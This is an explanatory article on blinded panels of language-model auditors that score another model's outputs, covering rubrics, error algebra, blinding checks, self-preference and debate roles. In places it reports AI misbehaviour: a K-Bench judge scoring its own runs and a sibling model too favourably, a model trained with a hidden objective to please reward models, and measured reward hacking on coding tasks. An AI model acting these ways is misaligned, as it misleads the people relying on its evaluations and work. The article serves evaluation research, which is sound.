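# Blinded auditing panels for scoring model outputs, and the exclusion of auditors from the audited model's family

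## What a blinded auditing panel is and what it measures

A blinded auditing panel is a group of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), sometimes joined by people, that scores passages written by another language model without knowing which model wrote them or under what circumstances. Researchers use these panels to measure things that have no answer key, such as whether a reply is harmful, whether it makes things up, or whether a change in training has made a model's writing worse. No single paper introduced the design. It draws on research into models as graders, most of it from 2025 and 2026, and on an older practice in medicine. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) notes that clinical trials blind their assessors so that knowledge of the treatment does not influence the assessment.

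### Why models score other models

The most obvious reason to use models as auditors is the volume of text. With a testing tool such as Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), one project can produce hundreds or thousands of transcripts, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and reading them all by hand would take up nearly all of a team's time. Simple programs cost less to run than models but miss too much. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a program that searched replies for telltale strings with a model that read them. The program labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

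Models can also grade work that would take an expert a long time to open and check. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific assistant. Three models, two of which were also among the nine, graded every result. The 4,806 assessments cost just under $1,000, or about 21 cents each. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call it the dominant way of evaluating language models and show how weakly researchers tend to check the judges.

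A judge needs a written standard, called a rubric. Brueckner and colleagues' rubric has eight dimensions, including scientific accuracy and honesty. Judges score each dimension from 0 to 10, using descriptions of what a 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 look like. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. A rubric for harm can be as short as one yes-or-no question with a definition of "harmful".

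Judges then apply the rubric in one of two ways, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one passage and gives it a score or a label. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison doesn't require the judge to decide what a score of 7 means, but the order of the two answers can decide the winner. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed every pair to their judges in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner after the swap, and they counted those cases as ties.

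Pointwise scoring is the natural choice for most audits. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), it suits tasks that call for an absolute judgement, such as grading a student's solution. A pairwise verdict that one passage is less harmful than another doesn't show whether both are harmful. A study can also use both methods. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), one model labelled 900 items in isolation and then judged the 450 pairs they formed, each pair in both orders.

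### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company wants to know whether a particular attack, meaning a prompt built to get a model past its safety training, makes its model write harmful text. The model writes 100 passages under attack and 100 without. 40 of the attacked passages and 10 of the unattacked ones are truly harmful, though in a real audit nobody would know these numbers, because the audit is run to estimate them. Three models from other companies score all 200 passages.

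The victim is the model that writes the passages. The word suits an attack best, but it also applies when researchers have changed the model's training instead. A passage is one piece of the victim's text, scored as a unit. A condition is the experimental arm that a passage comes from, so the example has two, attacked and unattacked. The auditors are the three models that score the passages, and they never converse with the victim. People can also be auditors. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human raters scored a sample of submissions without knowing the model family behind each one, the participant's condition, or the score an LLM judge had already given.

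"Model family" has several meanings. Models can be related because one company develops them, because they start from the same base model (the general-purpose network that developers then adapt), or because they learned from much of the same data. Two models can be related in one of these senses but not the others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on conversations that Anthropic's Claude had written. The resulting models are Llamas by base model but partly related to Claude through their added training data. In the invented example, the victim comes from family A and the auditors from families B, C and D, and the four families share no developer, base model or substantial body of training data. The company has kept family A off the panel because models may score their own writing, or a relative's, too highly.

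### One audit, step by step

The audit begins with the victim model writing its passages, ideally in answer to the same 100 requests in both conditions, so that only the attack differs. The researchers then freeze the set so that no one can regenerate a passage because it scored poorly. *SGHA* (2026), which compared methods for proposing research problems, brought in its five judges only after every output was final.

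Next, the researchers remove anything that would reveal the author or the condition. In the example, this includes every mention of the model's name, the file names, and the attack prompt. Brueckner and colleagues replaced folder names with codes and blacked out model and vendor names. They also withheld the cost per token, since prices can identify a vendor. The researchers then shuffle all 200 passages, attacked and unattacked together. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a new random order for each judge and stored the key linking labels to models where the evaluation could not access it.

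Each auditor now scores every passage without seeing the other auditors' verdicts, which gives 600 scores. Preferably, it also has no memory of its own earlier verdicts. The judge in *The Entanglement Wall*, for example, started a blank session for each item. The researchers combine the three scores for each passage by a rule they chose beforehand. For yes-or-no labels, the usual rule is a majority vote, so a passage counts as harmful when at least two of the three auditors call it harmful. For marks out of ten, the usual rule is the average. Brueckner and colleagues averaged the judges' overall marks and took a majority vote on whether the scientist who sent the request would have been satisfied.

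Someone then opens the key for the first time, sorts the passages back into their conditions and compares the results. If the auditors in the example made no mistakes, the company would find that 40% of the passages were harmful under attack and 10% were harmful without it, a rise of 30 percentage points.

### A rate, a difference or a ranking

The 40% is a rate, and the 30 points are a difference between conditions. When the company puts several victim models through the same attack to see which resists it best, the result is a ranking. It matters which of these a study reports, because the same bias can ruin one and leave another unaffected.

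If an auditor marks passages for safety from 0 to 10 and always gives one point too many, every average is a point too high. The difference between attacked and unattacked passages is still right, and so is the ranking of victims, as long as marks do not pile up at 10. If the auditor is generous only to family A, the difference is still right for a victim from that family, because the extra point is added in both conditions and cancels out. But the ranking may be wrong, because A's victim may overtake a better one. An auditor that is generous only to attacked passages shrinks the measured effect of the attack, but may not change the ranking if all the victims were attacked.

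Yes-or-no labels are less forgiving, and the algebra is short enough to give in full. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, adapts it from epidemiology, where a test that errs more in one group than in another has long been known to distort comparisons. Let p be the true share of harmful passages in a condition, α the share of harmless passages that the panel wrongly flags, and β the share of harmful ones that it misses. Then

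measured rate = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

and the error in that rate is b = α(1 − p) − βp. False alarms push it up and misses push it down. The error in a difference between two conditions is the b of one minus the b of the other.

Suppose the invented panel misses one harmful passage in ten and flags one harmless passage in twenty, both with and without the attack. Under attack it reports 36 true hits and 3 false alarms, or 39%, which is close to the true 40% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Without the attack it reports 9 true hits and an average of 4.5 false alarms, or 13.5%. The measured difference is 25.5 points instead of 30, so the panel understates the effect even though its error rates are the same in both conditions. If the false alarm rate under attack rises to one in five, perhaps because the attack leaves odd phrasing that makes harmless replies look suspect, the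 attacked rate becomes 48%. The measured difference is then 34.5 points, which overstates the effect by 4.5 points.

This problem appears in Crayton's own data. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then received a follow-up that either neutrally asked them to reconsider or pressured them. An automatic scorer labelled the replies that made unsupported claims. It looked accurate overall, with an F1 score (a summary of false alarms and misses in which 1 is perfect) of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 replies. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions, but with only 48 replies per condition, a statistical test could not rule out chance. A comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. By the scorer's labels, a follow-up expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral one. By the labels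 of the reference rater, a model from a family outside the test and blind to the hypotheses, the rise was 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

A second outside rater also gave 2.3. But both outside raters are language models, and Crayton collected no human labels, so the study shows that the size of the effect depends on the scorer but not what the true size is.

Rankings tend to change less than rates when the judge changes. The three judges in *K-Bench* put the nine models in nearly the same order (their agreement was 0.955 on a scale where 1 is identical), but their average marks ranged from 5.37 to 6.38. Two of the judges each put two models at or above the acceptable mark of 8, and the third put none there. Anthropic similarly considers Petri's scores rarely useful in absolute terms but generally informative in relative ones.

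Even when a panel does better, its results are not necessarily safe to rely on. The *K-Bench* judges disagreed about first place, the position most readers look at. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across all four families.

### Other meanings of "auditor" and "blind audit"

Readers from AI safety will know the term "auditor" in a different sense. In automated alignment auditing, software searches for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the auditor is the model that asks the questions. Petri, a tool for this kind of auditing, has three roles. The auditor invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding tools, the target responds, and the judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, whose *Inspect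 Petri* keeps the same roles. Petri's target corresponds to the victim in a blinded panel setup, and its judge corresponds to one of the panel's auditors. Petri's auditor is not part of the panel and is closer to whoever carries out the attack.

Confusing the questioner with the scorer matters because the questioner affects what the target model writes, while the scorer affects only how it is read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor (the questioner) transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking (here, cheating on coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The same panel did the scoring throughout, using three models from families that had no other part in the study. Papers do not all use "auditor"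 to mean the questioner. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) calls its four scoring models "Auditors", the name also used for members of an auditing panel.

In a "blind auditing game", investigators know which model they are examining and can question it freely but don't know what is wrong with it, whereas auditors on a blinded panel know what fault to look for but not where each passage came from. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game in which one team trained a model to do whatever it believed would please reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where users would dislike the result. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only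 send the model prompts, did not. Sheshadri and colleagues give the same kind of search to a software agent, with 56 models with planted behaviours to practise on.

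## What auditors are kept from knowing, and what they can still infer

Auditors need to know what fault they are looking for, so researchers have to decide fact by fact what to withhold. A fact that could bias a score may also help an auditor score correctly, and a capable auditor may infer a withheld fact from the passage itself.

### What to hide, and what it costs

Researchers usually hide the writer's identity first. An auditor that sees a company's name may base its score on the company's reputation, and one that sees its own name may show self-preference, scoring its own writing higher than it deserves. Hiding the name removes little useful information, because the merit of a passage rarely depends on who wrote it. Passages about models are an exception. If the audited model falsely claims to be another company's product, redacting the name also removes the false claim, so the auditors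 cannot mark it as an error.

Auditors are not told the condition because one that knows the victim model was under attack may look for harm and find it in an ambiguous sentence. Hiding the condition has a greater drawback here, because the condition is often part of the context that gives a passage its meaning. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to describe short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips one triangle coaxed or deceived the other, in others it chased the other, and in the rest both drifted at random. Three LLM judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles and how well it fitted the script. The judges needed the script to score the fit, and the script reveals the condition, so Zhang and colleagues showed them both, as earlier researchers had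 done with human raters.

In the invented audit of 200 passages, the company can more cleanly separate each passage's context from its experimental condition. Auditors should see the request the victim model answered, but not the attack prompt wrapped around it.

Auditors who know the hypothesis, which is the result the researchers expect, may settle doubtful cases in its favour, so that their errors all lean the same way instead of partly cancelling out. Withholding it has almost no drawback, since a rubric can define harm without mentioning why anyone is counting harmful replies. If the rubric's only question is about harm, though, auditors can still infer the subject of the study, but perhaps not the direction of the expected result.

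Expected scores are a more specific version of the same hint. Researchers may include them so that auditors use the scale in the same way, since without guidance one auditor's 6 can be another's 8. Describing what each mark means, without saying which marks are likely, is safer. Brueckner and colleagues mostly did this in K-Bench, but they also told judges in the rubric not to cluster their scores around 6 and 7. This warning applied to all nine models, so it didn't single any out, but it may have shifted scores overall.

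Auditors who see one another's verdicts may copy them, and three matching scores then provide little more evidence than one. But independent scoring gives up the chance to correct oversights. Brueckner and colleagues' judges opened about four output files per run, with individual averages ranging from 3.65 to 4.22. A judge that skipped the file with the error could not learn that another judge had read it.

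The victim's reasoning trace, the working text that some models write before their answer, can make a poor answer look carefully considered. It can also reveal the condition by mentioning the attack or instruction that defines it. But the trace can be the best evidence of what the victim did. Brueckner and colleagues gave their judges a digest of each run, listing every tool call, error and recovery, because judging honesty means comparing what a model claimed with what it did.

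### Blinding in K-Bench

In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues hid the models' identities from the judges and measured the favouritism that remained. Each of the nine models carried out every scientific request in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and produced a final answer, a record of its actions and sometimes a folder of files. The team withheld token costs and redacted vendor and model names, even where a model had mentioned them in its own text. They computed the coded folder names from a secret key so that no judge could work out a model's name from its code.

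Each judge received the original request, the redacted answer, the digest, a list of the output files, and read-only access to them. The team computed a digital fingerprint of every folder before and after judging, which confirmed that no judge had altered what another would see.

These steps removed the models' names but left differences in their behavior visible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked its own work an average of 23.9 times per run, compared with 0.58 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Claude finished 17.4% of its runs without leaving a file, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did so in 74.7%. A judge that reads the digest could tell such runs apart, even if it could not name the models.

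Because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5 were both judges and contestants, the team could measure how they treated their own runs. For each of them they calculated

self-preference = (own mark for itself − own average mark for the others) − (peers' mark for it − peers' average mark for the others)

A strict judge gives low marks to itself and to everyone else, so subtracting one of its marks from the other cancels out its strictness. Subtracting the peers' gap then removes the part that reflects real quality, at least as the other two judges see it.

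GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other eight models 5.06 on average, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges gave it 8.10 and the same eight models 6.09, a gap of 2.01. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 0.83 points larger, which is about twice the 0.42 points that separated first place from second in the final table. The same comparison for Grok 4.5 gives a difference of only 0.11.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the only judge to rank itself first. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. It ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Compared with its marks for other models of similar standing, it favoured Luna by 1.10 points.

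The judges may have disagreed about quality, so none of this proves that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the runs. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations in Luna's case. The panel flagged the two OpenAI models for overclaiming less often than any others, in 6.4% and 9.7% of assessments. A judge that penalised overclaiming more heavily than the others did would therefore rate both models highly without identifying them.

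The true figure could also be higher than 0.83. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge, but the other judges had already scored the weakest models near the bottom of the scale, so it could not score them much lower. This makes it look less harsh towards other models than it was. The team, who work for the company whose platform supplied the requests, did not have a person score any of the runs, so the judges' scores cannot be checked against an outside standard.

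### Scoring the same passages with less information

Researchers can test whether a particular fact sways auditors by having the same auditors rescore the same passages with that fact withheld. Three studies from 2026 did this, each withholding a different fact.

Zhang and colleagues removed expected scores from their judges' prompt. An early version gave a target range for each clip, such as 4 to 5 for intention when one triangle manipulates the other. The range came from an older study in which typical adults had averaged 4.3. Because the team wanted to compare the models with those same adults, the target made the comparison partly circular. They kept everything else, including the condition label, and sent the same descriptions back to the same three judges.

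Removing the target lowered the average intention score on the manipulation clips from 2.46 to 2.31, on a scale of 0 to 5, in the main version of the experiment, and from 2.33 to 2.25 in a variant with plainer images. The target had therefore pulled the scores up slightly, towards the human average. The main finding held without it, as the models still attributed far less intention than typical adults. The ranking of the clip types was less stable. The number of models that attributed most intention to the manipulation clips, less to the chases and least to the random movement rose from four to five in the main version and fell from one to none in the variant.

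*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) compared judges' scores with and without access to reasoning traces. Eight models received a company document containing an ambiguous safety warning, in some cases with an instruction to maximise profit. A panel of three LLM judges classed each of 3,600 responses as conservative, neutral or permissive, where permissive meant accepting a company expert's reassurance and not raising the alarm. With the traces visible, the main version of the profit instruction raised the share of permissive responses by 6.8 percentage points. When every response was scored again with the traces hidden, the rise was 6.7 points, even though roughly 200 labels changed (94% matched).

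The traces did contain a clue to the condition. A separate model classified them and found financial reasoning used to dismiss the risk in 24.2% of traces without the profit instruction and 36.1% with it. If the two conditions are equally common, an auditor that guessed "profit instruction" whenever it saw such reasoning would be right about 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. This may be why hiding the traces changed so little. The judges could also still see some of the reasoning in the brief rationale required in each response.

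In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested whether an LLM judge scored answers differently when it wasn't told what type of text the models had seen. They showed six models an image, a question about it and a sentence that was true, false or irrelevant. The judge, knowing the sentence type, scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. For the blind check, it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. Across 1,799 answers, the average score fell by 0.8 percentage points, and Lai and Huang saw no evidence that knowing the sentence type had materially inflated the scores.

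But a small average change can hide many changes in individual verdicts. The blind and informed verdicts agreed in 90.2% of cases and differed in about 176. Agreement was lower for false text, at 85.7%, than for true or irrelevant text, at 92.5% each. The average change of −0.8 also combines all three kinds of text, so a rise in one and a fall in another would cancel out, even though the study is about the differences between them.

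The reason for the changed verdicts is also uncertain, because blinding removed both the sentence and its label. Another run could withhold only the label, but that would be weak blinding, since the judge could usually tell whether the sentence is true by comparing it with the correct answer.

The same study illustrates why auditors should not see one another's verdicts. One of the two authors reviewed 719 of the informed judge's decisions and accepted 718, but could see the judge's label each time. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between people who score separately. A set of 200 manual labels, all for one model in one condition, matched the judge's labels in 99.5% of cases.

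### Recognising a writer without a name

Removing names does not fully blind auditors, because the writing can identify the model that produced it. Models differ in vocabulary, sentence length, layout and the claims they tend to make. An auditor can respond to these cues without being able to describe them.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether disguising the cues to authorship reduces self-preference. Five models answered multiple-choice questions, drawn from a set of 2,086, about long stories and articles and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, including pairs in which one answer was its own. It saw every pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, since quality cannot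 explain why a judge would choose it.

In a separate session, each judge labeled one answer in a pair as its own. Among the pairs where the judge had been wrong, claiming an answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This correlation does not show whether recognition causes the preference.

Mahbub and Feng disguised the judge's answer by replacing two of its words with synonyms that an outside model had helped to choose. The answer and the argument for it stayed the same. After this change, judges recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The drop in recognition was larger for the stronger models.

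Worse answers are unlikely to be the main reason the swaps changed the judges' preferences. Judges that had written neither answer changed their preferences much less when they saw the same altered pairs, and human raters found the original and altered versions equal in quality across 500 examples. The result also held for computer code. Rewriting programs in a different style, while ensuring they still passed the same tests, reduced recognition and made the judges more accurate.

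A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition rose, and so did the judge's preference for its own wrong answers, which suggests that style was not the only cue. The paraphrase had left the content alone, so each answer still defended a particular option, and the judge appeared to claim as its own, and prefer, the one it agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief.

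To test whether judges favored their own writing or their own choice, the researchers then swapped the explanations, so that each model's option came with the other's reasoning. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning, so familiar writing could outweigh their earlier choice. The two weaker models stuck more often with their original wrong option and became less accurate.

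The paraphrase result also makes the 0.63 harder to interpret. A model asked to identify its own answer may pick the one it agrees with, so a correct guess doesn't prove that it recognised a style.

Other evidence on how much recognition survives blinding is mixed and mostly indirect, because it measures favouritism rather than recognition. The two contestant judges in K-Bench worked under identical blinding, yet one showed a self-preference of 0.83 and the other 0.11. When Zhang and colleagues left out the 60 of 324 scores in which judge and model came from the same family, the median intention score for each type of clip did not change. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because a median of whole-number marks can hide small shifts. The material may also matter, since a description of a 20-second animation probably gives a judge less to recognise than a full record of a scientific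 task.

Synonym swaps are a fairly safe precaution for a panel, but Mahbub and Feng tested them on pairs of answers with a known solution, so the benefit may not carry over to auditors that score one passage at a time. Having an outside model paraphrase every passage would hide more of the style, but it could also soften a harmful sentence or repair a mistake. In an audit of writing quality, paraphrasing would destroy what the auditors are supposed to score. Any disguise also has to leave the content in place, because the auditors need it to do the audit.

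### Checking whether the blinding worked

Researchers can test a panel's blinding with a check borrowed from clinical trials, in which patients or assessors guess who received which treatment. After scoring all the passages, each auditor guesses which condition each passage came from and which model wrote it, and may answer "don't know". Asking earlier would draw the auditor's attention to facts it is meant to ignore.

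A common summary of such guesses is Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang. Researchers calculate it separately for each condition:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index is near 0 for random guessing, 1 if every guess is right, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose an auditor in the invented audit guesses the condition of the 100 attacked passages correctly 60 times and wrongly 20 times, and answers "don't know" for the other 20. The index is 0.40, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.16, so the auditor is doing better than chance. For the 100 unattacked passages, it guesses correctly 45 times and wrongly 35 times. The index is then 0.10, with a margin of about ±0.17, which is compatible with chance.

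Separate figures for attacked and other passages matter because some auditors favour one answer. An auditor that calls every passage "attacked" is right half the time overall, the same as random guessing. Its index is 1 for the attacked passages and −1 for the others, which shows a bias towards one answer rather than an ability to tell the passages apart.

Auditors' guesses about which model family wrote a passage need a different baseline. When a panel audits a single model from family A, an auditor that always answers "family A" is right every time without recognising anything. Researchers can add passages by other models as decoys and compare how often the auditor names family A for the audited model's passages and for the decoys. With equal numbers of passages from four families, random guessing would be right 25% of the time on average.

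An auditor may also guess correctly because the attack worked. In the invented audit, an auditor that guesses "attacked" for the 50 truly harmful passages (40 attacked, 10 not) and "unattacked" for the rest is right 130 times out of 200, or 65%, based only on the harm it was supposed to detect. Clinical trials face the same problem when patients who recover conclude that they received the real drug. Researchers can avoid this by comparing guesses among passages with the same score. If an auditor can still tell attacked from unattacked passages among those it scored as harmless, it is using a clue other than harm, such as odd phrasing left by the attack.

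A model auditor's guess in a fresh session, like those of Mahbub and Feng's judges, measures what the auditor can infer, which may be more than it inferred while scoring. A correct guess doesn't prove bias, because an auditor can know the condition and still score fairly. When auditors guess better than chance, researchers can remove the clue, have the passages rescored and see whether the difference between conditions changes. If it does, anchor items (passages with a known correct score) can help show which set of scores is more accurate.

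## How the judgement is divided among auditor roles

Papers use the word "role" for three ways of dividing work among auditors. Auditors can answer different questions about a passage, such as whether it is harmful, coherent or true. They can take different stances on one question, with one auditor arguing that a passage is harmful and another that it isn't. Or they can work at different stages, with one screening the passages, others scoring them and another settling disputes. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, defines "role" broadly enough to cover all three and notes that one model may fill several roles at once. Each kind of role produces a different output, so researchers have to combine the outputs differently.

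### Questions, stances and stages

Separate questions stop one quality of a passage from hiding another. In the invented audit of 200 passages, an attacked reply might contain alarming words but make no sense. An auditor that gives only one overall mark has to decide how much the nonsense offsets the harm. With separate answers, the company can make that decision in advance, for example by counting an attack as successful only if the reply is both harmful and coherent. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a dangerous reply that is also accurate and well written would get two good marks out of three.

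Pita (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*. AMALIA, Portugal's national language model, labelled 748 Reddit posts, translated into Portuguese, by whether they expressed a moral attitude to authority. It labelled them using a single question and then using several small yes-or-no questions. Under the rule, a post counts if it refers to an authority or the social order and also either takes a stance on obedience or judges a power-holder. A stance on hierarchy or tradition as values is enough by itself.

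A fixed rule that combines an auditor's answers to small questions lets researchers trace a verdict to its parts, but it works only if the auditor can answer those questions. Against human labels, AMALIA's F1 was 0.711 at best with a single question but only 0.359 with the rule. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.753 with the single question and 0.725 with the rule.

Giving auditors a stance helps them find evidence. A critic looking for harm may notice a line that a neutral reader would skip, and a defender may point out that the line belongs to a piece of fiction. Researchers shouldn't count these arguments as votes, because an average of the critic's and defender's marks would depend on how strongly each prompt was worded. An adjudicator therefore reads both arguments and gives the score.

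Auditing in stages saves effort, since a quick screening step can remove obvious refusals and leave the difficult passages for better auditors. But later auditors never see what the screening wrongly removes. If screening misses one harmful passage in ten and scoring misses one in ten of the rest, the panel misses 19% of the harmful passages (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). It would find about 32 of the 40 harmful passages in the attacked condition.

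The last stage needs a rule for settling disputes, and the choice of rule can change the result. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges decided whether two agents, one running on Claude and the other on GPT-4o, had succeeded in airline and retail conversations. The judges split two to two on 27% of conversations. Counting those ties as failures made the measured gap between the agents wrong by 2.7 points for airlines and 0.5 for retail. Counting them as successes exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points. The analysis was exploratory and covered only two agents, but it is a good reason to set the rule before anyone opens the key.

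### A critic, a defender and a judge

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tested a panel whose roles were divided by stance. They used their own dataset, HAJailBench, which contains 11,100 replies to harmful requests, scored for safety by people. Most of the requests were embedded in a jailbreak attack. In the best version of the panel, one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, filled every main role under different prompts.

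A filter first marks very short replies and plain refusals as safe. For each remaining reply, the model picks the five aspects of safety that matter most, and all the roles use the same five. The critic lists possible violations and proposes a risk level. The defender offers innocent readings or missing context and proposes its own risk level. The two respond to each other for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agree or start repeating themselves.

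The judge then reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 or 2 means completely safe and 9 or 10 means direct, detailed help with something harmful. Lin and colleagues derive a five-level risk label and a yes-or-no label from this score, so the critic and defender influence the result only through their arguments.

The panel's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the debate it was 0.57, and with a single round it was 0.70. Fourth and fifth rounds lowered it slightly.

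OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.76 by reading each reply once with the same rubric. The debate therefore brought a small model close to a stronger one, but this comparison doesn't show whether debate would also help the stronger one. Because one model played both sides, the gain must have come from working through both cases or from the extra computation, rather than from information from a second model.

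The human labels have a weakness that may favour GPT-4o. One person scored each reply, and two more people reviewed it only if that score and those of two model judges, one of which was GPT-4o, differed by more than two points. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but they would never have reviewed a reply on which the first person and both models made the same mistake.

### Whether role prompts create independent opinions

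A critic and a defender are prompted to disagree, so their disagreement is weak evidence that a passage is hard to judge. Pita faced this problem when trying to explain AMALIA's mistakes on 46 posts, where it had found a moral attitude to authority and the human annotators had unanimously found none. Pita had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read each post twice, once under a charitable prompt and once under a sceptical one. The same model settled disagreements in a third pass, and Pita withheld the human labels from all three passes.

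The two readings agreed 63% of the time before the third pass. Pita warns that this figure measures "prompt-induced divergence", since both readers were the same model. Milder prompts might have raised it without any change in the posts. Agreement between two people would have given some indication of how clear the categories were.

The panel blamed 78% of the mistakes on surface features, such as general moral outrage or the mere mention of a powerful person. When Pita kept only the posts on which both readings agreed, the share rose to 88%, so the finding doesn't depend on the third pass. It may still depend on Claude, because a misunderstanding of the category by Claude would affect all the passes.

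Role prompts can also have almost no effect, or make an auditor worse. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models mark answers to questions with known solutions. They gave five of the models six role prompts, including a strict and a lenient one. When Qwen3-14B answered in a single word, its accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points across the six prompts, although individual verdicts could have changed in ways that cancelled out. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% under the lenient prompt because it accepted wrong answers. When Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% under the strict prompt. A panel made up of one weak model in several roles would disagree more, but much of the disagreement would come from errors.

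*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested whether varied prompts improve a panel's predictions of A/B test results. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to real users. Panels that took eight votes from each of two prompts did no better, within the margin of error, than panels that took all sixteen from one. Mixing two models didn't clearly help either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that even auditors from different families can share errors.

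There is some evidence to the contrary in *More Is Not More* (2026), where telling seven models to answer as particular people clearly widened the range of opinions they generated. Most of the gain came from naming an occupation, and then adding demographic details brought no consistent improvement. A wide range of opinions is useful for simulating public debate, but an audit needs auditors who don't make the same mistakes. A role prompt may still help an auditor notice evidence it would miss with a neutral prompt, as in Lin and colleagues' debate, even if it doesn't add an independent vote.

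### Why auditors should score before seeing other verdicts

Auditors that see one another's verdicts may copy them, and may also judge less consistently. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge choose the better of two answers, then hear from a critic whose prompt encouraged disagreement. They repeated each comparison after a change that shouldn't affect the winner, such as reversing the order of the answers, lengthening one, or adding a claim that most people preferred one.

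After one round of debate, the judge's choice stayed the same under these changes less often in all nine pairings of judge and critic. When DeepSeek-V3 was both judge and critic, for instance, the share of choices that stayed the same after a change of order fell from 82% to 72% on one set of questions. Further rounds didn't reverse the drop. This measure mostly counts any change of verdict, so part of the drop may be ordinary instability from a longer conversation.

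Ma and colleagues also had several models judge separately, then had another model read all their judgements. This arrangement stayed within about 2% of a single judge's consistency, so reading other opinions is less risky when each auditor has formed its own first.

Laddha and colleagues found that debate also lowered accuracy. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's and revised their own. The best debate reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for the same model working alone. The best mixed team reached 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread. Debate may have helped in Lin and colleagues' study but hurt in this one because Lin and colleagues' roles argued about harm, which depends more on interpretation, while Laddha and colleagues'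 judges had the right answer in front of them.

An adjudicator may also repeat an accusation without checking it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six model agents, acting for different companies, each handled one step and filed a report. An agent could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought a fault had begun. A separate model then read the reports and decided whether there was a fault and who had caused it.

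In 7,996 fault-free episodes where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor correctly accused no one. Because there was no fault to find, these episodes don't show whether the auditor could find one unaided. When an agent had raised a false alarm in a fault-free episode, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4% of the time if the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% of the time if they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor may have been copying the false alarms, but those episodes may also have looked more suspicious to begin with.

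Episodes with a real fault give stronger evidence. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had named the true source, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases when it read the reports, but in 60.3% when it read the original documents. When Arslan deleted only the phrase in which agents named the step they suspected, the auditor's success in these cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. When the agents had been right, the same deletion lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did 8.5 to 39 points better without a wrong suggestion, so using a stronger auditor doesn't remove the problem.

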